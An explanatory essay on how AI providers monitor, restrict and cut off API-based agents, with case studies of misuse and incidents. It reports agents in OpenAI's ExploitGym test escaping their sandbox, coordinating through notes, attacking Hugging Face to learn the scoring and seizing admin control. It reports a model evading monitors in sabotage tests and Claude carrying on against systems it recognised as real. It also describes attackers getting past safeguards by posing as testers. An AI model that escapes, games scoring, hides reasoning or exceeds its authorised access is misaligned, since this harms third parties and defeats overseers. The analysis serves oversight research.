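# API business models and provider monitoring as a constraint on AI agents

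## What is the argument that selling access keeps AI agents under control?

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, feeding back the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. Companies use agents to write and test software, search through records and operate a computer's desktop. A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Customers use these closed-weight models through an API (application programming interface), which sends requests to servers that the company controls and returns the answers. They pay by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, publish open-weight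 models that anyone can download.

Some people consider the sale of access a safety mechanism, because an agent on a closed-weight model has to send a request to the provider's servers before every action, and the provider can read the request and refuse it. The essay *Can’t we just unplug it?* recounts a conversation in which policymakers asked whether one could unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. The provider can stop this kind of agent by refusing its requests, and they argue that it will keep that control because it earns its money by selling access. Others expect customers to want agents that no outside company can read or switch off, and expect someone to sell them.

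### One step of an agent

Suppose a firm sets an agent to clean up its customer database. The provider, meaning the company that developed the model and sells access to it, runs the model. A separate program, the harness, runs the agent's loop, holds its memory and carries out its actions, often on the firm's own machines. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the circuit between the two:

1. The harness sends a request containing the task and a list of available tools, with a description of the inputs each tool takes.
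2. The model runs on the provider's servers. If the next move needs a tool, the answer names the tool and supplies its arguments, for instance the text of a database query.
3. The harness runs the query. The model cannot do this itself.
4. The harness sends a new request with the original messages, the model's answer and the output of the query.
5. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

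OpenAI documents much the same flow for its own API, so little here hangs on one company's design.

The provider gets a good deal of information about an agent because each request repeats what went before. By the fiftieth step, a request can contain the record of the previous forty-nine, unless the harness has trimmed it. The provider also has the model's chosen action before the harness carries it out, so it can prevent the action by refusing at that point.

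But the provider cannot see the firm's machines. It receives a tool's description and whatever output the harness reports, and not the code behind the tool. If the tool is an ordinary command line, the command reveals much of what the agent is doing. If the firm has written its own tool and named it "nightly cleanup", the provider sees the name, a few arguments and perhaps the word "done", and cannot tell whether the tool archived ten records or deleted ten million. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define themselves. The provider also cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the harness ran the tool or reported its real output. The exceptions are a few tools that run on the provider's side, which at Anthropic include web search and a sandbox for executing code. Users may also combine models from several companies in one agent, as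 *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes, and each company then sees only part of the agent's activity.

### Custody, visibility and revocation

"Control" of an agent can mean three things, and a company can have one without the others. Custody is physical control of the running copy of the weights. Visibility is the ability to read, record or automatically analyse what the agent sends and receives. Revocation is the ability to withdraw access from a customer, a region or a product.

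Visibility is the easiest for a provider to give up. Chan and colleagues point out that whoever runs a model has its inputs and outputs by default but may choose not to keep them. Many business customers insist on a contract term called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider stores nothing once it has processed a request. The provider can still use software to scan each request as it passes. By early 2024, some cloud companies were selling language models under ZDR, and some also let customers switch off the safety filters. Even with the filters on, a live scan catches only what someone can recognise at that moment, and an investigator who asks a month later what the agent did will find no stored record with the provider.

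On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud arm AWS sells access to models from several developers, Anthropic's access to customers' prompts and outputs changed twice while its models stayed in AWS's custody. Developers cannot enter the accounts in which their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, and for years prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains. Less than three months later, Anthropic backed down under pressure from large customers, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports.

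A provider can revoke a customer's access without reading any of its traffic, and it can also restrict access to different degrees. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures that range from blocking particular users, through capping requests and removing features, to shutting the model down. These measures all depend on the developer's control over access, so the paper excludes open-weight models from its scheme. It also raises the concern that a provider might keep this power but become afraid to use it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. A provider that withdrew a model used in thousands of other companies' products would break those products and send the customers to a competitor.

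In theory, a developer could cut off a customer even after handing over the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, considers models that run on the customer's own hardware but need a licence key that expires. The developer could decline to renew the key, though it could not monitor use in the meantime, and Shevlane expects the lock to be weaker than one on a server.

### Five ways to supply a model

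The table lists arrangements in order, from the one that leaves a model's developer the most control to the one that leaves it none. A hosting company here is any company that runs models on its servers for customers. Private deployment means running a closed-weight model in an environment that the customer or its cloud company controls.

| Arrangement | Custody | Visibility | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
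| Provider's own API | Provider | Provider, within the limits of its contracts | Provider |
| Cloud company's marketplace | Cloud company | Cloud company; the provider only if the terms allow | Cloud company; the provider through its contract with that company |
| Private deployment | Customer or its cloud company | Customer; others only if it agrees | Customer; the provider through a licence at most |
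| Hosted open weights | Hosting company | Hosting company, within the limits of its contracts | Hosting company, for its own servers only |
| Self-hosted open weights | User | User | User; the owner of any rented hardware |

In the second row, the provider has already lost physical control, which is easy to miss because the customer still buys "Claude" through an API. Securosis, a security research firm, argues that regulated companies and European organisations chose Bedrock precisely because the model developers could not see their data.

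Poolside, which sells AI for software development, goes further by offering private deployment. It tells customers that it does not access their data, and its newer installations can run models on processors inside the customer's own environment.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the public release of a model's weights, because until then developers can still update filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. That is the right boundary for recalling a model, but the boundary for monitoring it can fall two rows higher.

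The order of the rows also reflects only the developer's control. A hosting company that serves a Chinese open-weight model can read an agent's traffic and close the account, while a bank's private deployment of a closed-weight model may have no outside observer. The hosting company's control is limited, though, because the customer can move the same weights to another host or run them on its own hardware.

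*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studied how people outside the AI companies might detect systems that have escaped human control. For an agent that runs entirely on its operator's hardware, it found external traces "close to zero", with no bill to inspect and no third party involved. Agents on rented hardware leave slightly more evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies renting out the hardware could notice very large deployments by the computing power they use.

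### Where the idea came from

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the deliberate version of this arrangement "structured access". He was writing during a debate over "publication norms", in which researchers asked which models, code and data a laboratory should publish and which it should hold back. He argued that holding back pieces does not work, because no partial disclosure lets people do only the good things. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users then either got no text at all or found substitute code online and got all of its output, including the offensive text.

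A model is also a tool, however, and a developer can let people use it without handing over the design. Shevlane divided the controls this makes possible into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building a copy without the restrictions, for instance by training another model on its answers (now usually called distillation). His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had made available through an API in 2020. OpenAI classed proposed uses as generally safe, forbidden or to be decided case by case, and it could monitor users, block offenders and change the rules later.

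Shevlane noted that commercial motives partly explained the GPT-3 arrangement, but he treated them as part of an objection to structured access, not as a reason to trust it. The objection is that structured access concentrates power in developers, who may decide badly about who gets what, especially when they have a service to sell. He proposed putting these decisions under government rules or independent bodies. He added that publishing weights does not spread that power either, since each user can use the model freely but has no say over how others use it.

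Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the abilities a developer loses over any downloaded copy of its model: monitoring use, limiting its rate, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed-weight model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

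Safeguards inside the weights do not replace monitoring by the provider. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Licences do not replace monitoring either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military users had adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

### Two arguments about commerce

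With the terms in place, the optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. The most capable agents depend at every step on servers that a provider or its cloud partner controls.
2. This dependence lets someone notice a harmful agent and stop it.
3. Providers profit from the arrangement.
4. So commerce will preserve it, even while commerce repairs other weaknesses of agents that customers dislike.

Poor memory is the usual example of such a weakness. The model keeps nothing between requests unless the harness stores it and sends it back. An agent that forgets last week's plan is probably less dangerous, but it is also a worse product, and providers are fixing it. Anthropic, for example, already trains its models to use a standard memory tool that runs on the customer's side. Forgetfulness is therefore not a reliable safeguard. Dependence on the provider's servers looks more likely to last because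 the provider benefits from it.

Bollinger and colleagues make a strong version of the first premise. They describe an "inference chokepoint," in which an agent with frontier-level abilities has to route its reasoning through a small number of cloud companies, so traffic to those companies is the most reliable sign an outsider can look for. They base this on a handful of expert interviews and expect outsiders to see less as agents move onto local machines. One interviewee put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised chips that run these models, which is too many for a laptop but within reach of a mid-sized company.

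An advocate might reply that this is not the argument's weak point, which is fair while the best models stay closed. The argument depends on the third premise. To charge for tokens, a provider needs to keep custody of the model and meter its use. It does not need to read the traffic, and doing so costs money and can lose sales, as the Bedrock customers showed. If the profit motive ensures only custody, the provider will always be able to switch off an agent but may not know which one to switch off.

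The opposing argument starts from the buyer:

1. Customers pay for privacy, low cost and independence from any one supplier.
2. Substitutes exist that offer these: open-weight models, self-hosting and private deployment.
3. A provider that insists on watching, or charges too much for a model it can withdraw, loses work to the substitutes.
4. So commerce will carry agents out of the provider's sight, and many of them out of its reach.

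Anthropic's retreat on data retention supports the first premise. The argument depends on the second, especially on whether the substitutes are good enough for the work that matters. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months. Many customers can accept a model that old. The most capable agents, which worry people most, would stay on provider servers for as long as the gap lasts. But a steady gap would only delay the loss of control, because within about a year agents running on models that nobody can withdraw will do whatever agents can do today on models that providers can withdraw.

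The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because selling access can leave a provider in control of its model but less able to see how customers use it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise of this kind, in which the customer controls the cloud infrastructure that holds the data for detecting misuse, while the model remains available only as a service.

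## How does a provider watch an agent and cut it off?

A provider that runs the model can check a customer before the first request, check each answer as the model produces it, and later review any records it keeps. Only some of these checks are fast enough to stop an agent in the middle of a task.

| Stage | What the provider needs to know | How soon it can affect a running agent |
|---|---|---|
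| Identity check | Who the customer is and what work it plans | Not at all; the check comes before access |
| Classifiers | The request and the answer so far | During the step |
| Refusal or fallback | Which classifier reacted | During the step |
| Stored logs | Past prompts and answers | Not at all by themselves |
| Analysis across sessions and accounts | Stored traffic, and identifiers that link it | Once a pattern has built up |
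| Human review | What the flagged conversations contain | Once somebody has read them |
| Suspension | Which key, user, account or organisation to block | At the next request |

### Checks before access

The identity checks OpenAI introduced for its API in 2025 covered organisations, not individual users, an analyst told IT Brew (2025). An API customer may be an app with a million users, whose requests all arrive under the app's account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, such customers should attach to each request a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each end user. The code is optional and can be a scrambled email address, which lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are.

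OpenAI runs extra checks before it unlocks sensitive abilities. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who want fewer restrictions on security work must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Those who don't will return to ordinary access. Organisations must describe the defensive work they plan to do, and OpenAI weighs those plans along with their identity and the risks.

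A provider can use this information to settle questions that the text of a request leaves open. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and these testers do many of the same things as criminals. Anthropic distinguishes the two by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It decided to block requests for this kind of work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

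An identity check can't predict what an agent will do weeks later, and it gives little protection against someone using a verified customer's stolen credentials. It can also be too slow for an emergency. When US export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

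### Checks during a step

The quickest check on a running agent is a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for signs of harmful use. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, classifiers examine every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. This suits agents, which get much of what they read from tools rather than from the person who set the task. It also means a file or web page can trigger a classifier during a harmless task.

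Reading all of this traffic with a large model would be expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the cost. In one version, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a second classifier roughly three times its size. The small classifier could flag too many harmless exchanges without causing refusals, because it only escalated the exchanges it flagged. It still accounted for about 77% of the system's cost because it read every exchange.

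The final version used a probe as its first stage to reduce computation. The probe does a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. In a trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation of classifiers.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model then reasons about how dangerous the answer is and can block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs another check to determine whether to resume.

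The model may decline a request because of its training, or a separate classifier may block it. Anthropic reports both to the harness as refusals, with a label that identifies the classifier if one was responsible. In some cases the provider passes the request to a weaker model instead. For example, when Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, Opus 5 answers it (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). This happens automatically in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to set it up. If they haven't, the harness gets a refusal, and what the agent does next depends on how its developer programmed it. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything.

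Fallback is a mild kind of revocation. The agent keeps running but is less capable in the area that worries the provider. Wrongly flagging a request therefore does less harm, so the provider can set its classifiers to flag more of them. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". At launch, Fable 5's margin covered almost all of biology. After Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were unnecessary.

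### What a single request cannot show

Conversations that each look like ordinary research may together be preparation for an attack. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it.

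Neither conversation contains enough evidence on its own, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this problem if it still read one conversation at a time. The provider needs to have some record of the first conversation when the second arrives, and to know that the same person was behind both.

An agent's request includes its earlier steps, which give a classifier some context. But the request doesn't include last week's session, or another part of the job that the same person gave to a second agent under a different account. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

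According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a provider that looks at one interaction at a time can miss patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* adds espionage and extortion campaigns. Anthropic notes that stolen credentials are also hard to detect, because the provider needs some knowledge of how an account normally behaves to notice that it is behaving abnormally.

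All of this depends on stored logs. Anthropic automatically deletes these logs after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that customers with zero data retention still face live checks and enforcement.

The provider does not have to own the storage. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Its software compares related interactions in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the category and severity but does not see the text. Anthropic plans to analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer. Both designs still compare activity across sessions, but they change who can read the evidence.

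### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Stored data also helps with a problem of arithmetic. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any provider's traffic. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- true flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

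Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would cut off roughly a thousand innocent customers for each guilty one. If it asked people to check the flags first, at ten minutes per flag, it would need more than 200 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Now add a second stage that considers each flagged session in context, for instance alongside the account's history. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones:

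- true flags: 9.5 × 0.9 ≈ 8.6
- false flags: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

One person could check these 19 or so cases in a little over three hours, and nearly half would be actually harmful. But the provider would miss about 1.4 harmful sessions a day, up from 0.5 with the filter alone.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If the first stage flags a penetration tester as a criminal, the second may well do the same. If the second stage kept 5% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, 500 would remain rather than 10.

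The two stages are more likely to be independent if the second has information that the first lacked, such as stored data on earlier sessions or related accounts. A larger classifier that rereads the same exchange may judge it better, but it does so from the same evidence. Even at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues achieved, a provider would flag 5,000 of every 10 million exchanges. That is far too many if each flag closes an account, though it is tolerable if each flag blocks only one answer.

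Another problem with the example is that the second stage considers only sessions the filter has flagged. The filter might have flagged neither of Houze's two conversations. To find them, the provider has to compare traffic that looked harmless when it arrived, so keeping only suspicious traffic isn't enough.

### Human review

Automated systems choose what human reviewers look at. At Anthropic, a small group of approved reviewers can open a customer's retained conversations if software has flagged the conversations for potential serious harm, or if the customer asks in writing. The reviewers can't copy or export the text, and a tamper-proof log records each time they open a conversation. OpenAI sends accounts that cross its risk thresholds to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a person.

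Human reviewers can weigh an explanation or ask for more information, but they can't keep pace with an agent that acts every few seconds. The system that sends them cases can also cause delay. In March 2026, the monitor on OpenAI's internal coding agents examined sessions only after they had ended, then sent suspicious ones to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). By the time Astra was released, OpenAI's internal monitoring could page staff who had the power to stop a running job.

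Under the newer privacy arrangements, the customer's own staff read the flagged material. They are well placed to recognise a colleague's legitimate project or an unexplained login. But if the customer itself is the attacker, it receives the detailed evidence, and the provider would have to act on its real-time checks and whatever limited signal it receives.

### From a warning to a suspension

OpenAI's mildest measure is to hold back an answer while an extra check runs. If an account has recently sent many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may run extra checks on all of its requests for a time. It can also make Astra refuse a wider range of questions from accounts it considers high-risk.

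For biology and chemistry, OpenAI can block a single end user through the safety identifier, but says it currently has no way to unblock that user. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If it keeps sending such requests past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

The procedure for cybersecurity can be faster. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity exceeds a threshold. If the customer supplies safety identifiers, OpenAI can limit the suspension to one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. For customers with zero data retention, it may also block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. The restriction lasts seven days, and a customer that can't wait that long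 can appeal. OpenAI can also close an account permanently, with a separate appeal process.

Sometimes the most precise thing to cut off is an API key, the secret code a customer's software uses to identify itself. If a thief has copied the key, the customer can cancel it and carry on with a new one, whereas closing the account would cut off the customer as well as the thief.

Once a suspension takes effect, the agent's next request fails and the harness gets an error instead of an action. This can stop an agent within seconds if it depends entirely on that provider. But it doesn't undo the previous action or halt a program the harness has already started on the customer's machines. If the customer splits its work among several providers, the others may keep answering the agent's requests.

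### When the agent itself misbehaves

Many of these checks are meant to catch customers who want to do harm. But an agent can also do something its customer never asked for, such as deleting files to make a test pass, even when the customer has a verified identity and a clean history and made a harmless request.

The useful evidence is a mismatch between what the customer asked for and what the agent did. For Astra, OpenAI uses a monitor that reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it acts). The monitor looks for signs such as unauthorised transfers of sensitive data or destructive changes that the user did not request. OpenAI has also described a monitor that follows a long-running agent through the whole task, because a single action may look reasonable on its own.

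When Astra's monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can inspect what happened and let the agent continue. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. Involving the customer makes more sense for misbehaviour than for misuse, because the customer is usually the potential victim of misbehaviour and knows best what it wanted the agent to do.

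The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Its coverage also depends on how the customer connects. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to Astra in the Chat Completions API, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In the newer Responses API, some customers send requests with no lasting link between them. The monitor still examines these requests and can raise alerts, but it can't assemble them into a complete record or pause the agent automatically.

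Even with complete coverage, the monitor depends on the agent's reasoning being informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes complete sabotage tasks without the internal monitors detecting it. Most of the evidence comes from tests of this kind. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but still concluded that it needs ways to audit its models that do not rely on reading their reasoning.

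## What has provider monitoring caught, and what has it missed?

Providers have caught spies and extortion gangs using their models and have cut off their access. They have also failed to notice their own models attacking other companies from the providers' servers. The first three cases in the table involved people using a provider's service, and the last two began in a developer's own tests.

| Case | Who noticed | After how long | What ended it |
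|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Unknown, but the campaign was under way | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Attacks with a stolen customer key, reported in 2026 | Anthropic | About three weeks of use | Anthropic disrupted the operation |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos, 2026 | Unclear; Bloomberg made it public | Unclear | Unclear |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Within days; OpenAI took 11 days to trace it to its own models | Hugging Face cut network access |
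| Anthropic's security tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to about three months | Nobody at Anthropic stepped in; one model stopped by itself |

### Attackers with customer accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had Claude do 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

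The operators got past Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive testing. They also split the work into tasks that looked legitimate separately, so checking one exchange at a time revealed little. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could work. But such a pattern takes time to emerge, and the group used that time to launch its campaign. Anthropic's account gives no start date, so outsiders can't work out how long the group was active before it was detected.

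The bans stopped the group from using those accounts but could not recover stolen data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, and a ban on Claude accounts would not have affected that access. Because Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, it would not know if the same people carried on with another company's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

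Criminals linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters stole AI API keys during several break-ins. They used one legitimate customer's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another attack by the collective, intruders went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that takes days to notice such attackers probably can't protect the current victim, though it can still protect the next one.

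Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable, not as typical misuse. They probably make the monitoring look slower than it is, because there is no case to write up when a classifier blocks an attacker's first request.

### What the counts leave out

OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. In its coverage of OpenAI's October 2025 report, the technology news site Parameter said the company had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a case about a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that spreads its material through social media. OpenAI banned the cluster.

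Google reported earlier in 2026 that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Google also disables malicious accounts on its own model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' AI tools.

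According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets its leads from intelligence partners and public sources as well as from detection tools and enforcement staff. Someone outside the company may therefore have noticed some of the misuse first, so a ban in one of these reports does not always show that monitoring worked.

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans. The figures below for 2024 and 2026 come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), respectively. The 2025 figures come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a site that collects such disclosures.

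| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or stricter rules, and the totals do not separate these causes. They include people banned for breaking the terms of service or for connecting from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from about 3% to about 11%, so Anthropic may have been banning more people by mistake or become more willing to admit mistakes.

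Attackers make up a small part of the total. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to analyse. Even a complete count of banned attackers would leave out those Anthropic never noticed, so it would not show what share of attackers the company catches.

Estimating how many attackers a provider misses requires a set of cases found without the provider's help, and a check of how many the provider already knew about. A few such cases exist. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes one in which one person used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. It is an online wiki entry, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' own reports. Gambit Security, a security firm, disclosed the campaign in February 2026 after recovering the attacker's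 materials.

Other attackers also divide their work between several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding people who did this. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) described a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model. The 2025 report also describes a Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier ban.

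Some unauthorised users avoid notice by making only harmless requests. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into the model without permission and let colleagues use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The group asked only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice and shut it out. A classifier that looks for harmful requests would not flag a request for a website, so Anthropic could have caught the group only by checking who was asking. The group had apparently done no harm when the article appeared, but it reportedly still had access.

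### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym on thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a target program inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another notes in a shared internal service, and then found a way out to the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to try to learn how the test was scored.

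*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had custody of the models, ran the agents on its own servers and could read everything they wrote, with no customer's privacy to consider.

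Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which it detected from a combination of security signals that it was using language models to sort through. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and ended after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but that it didn't know which model was responsible. It could not even tell whether the model was closed or open-weight. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own network but could not switch them off. OpenAI could switch them off but did not know that they were its own.

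On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a security tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. When Hugging Face replied on 20 July that it had already done so, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. This was 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

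The alert on 19 July was partly luck. OpenAI's technical report attributes it to agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those attacks played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. If the agents had kept to their tasks, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the breach only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings too, which it made public in August:

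- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board to get around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service. They took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

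OpenAI's monitoring worked, at least partly, on three occasions before the attack, but the people who received the warnings did not stop the tests for long enough to find out what was going on. The leaders handling the July outage also did not know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as both missing warnings and failing to act on them, though most of the evidence points to a failure to act.

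Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could use its control of the model to respond. But even a company with sole custody of a model may need time to find every running copy. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage. It didn't find and shut down one little-used version from the same model family until 29 July.

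### Records that nobody had read

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In six runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the tests had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

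In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another incident, an unreleased model worked out that its target was real and stopped. Nobody was monitoring the logs as the tests ran. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

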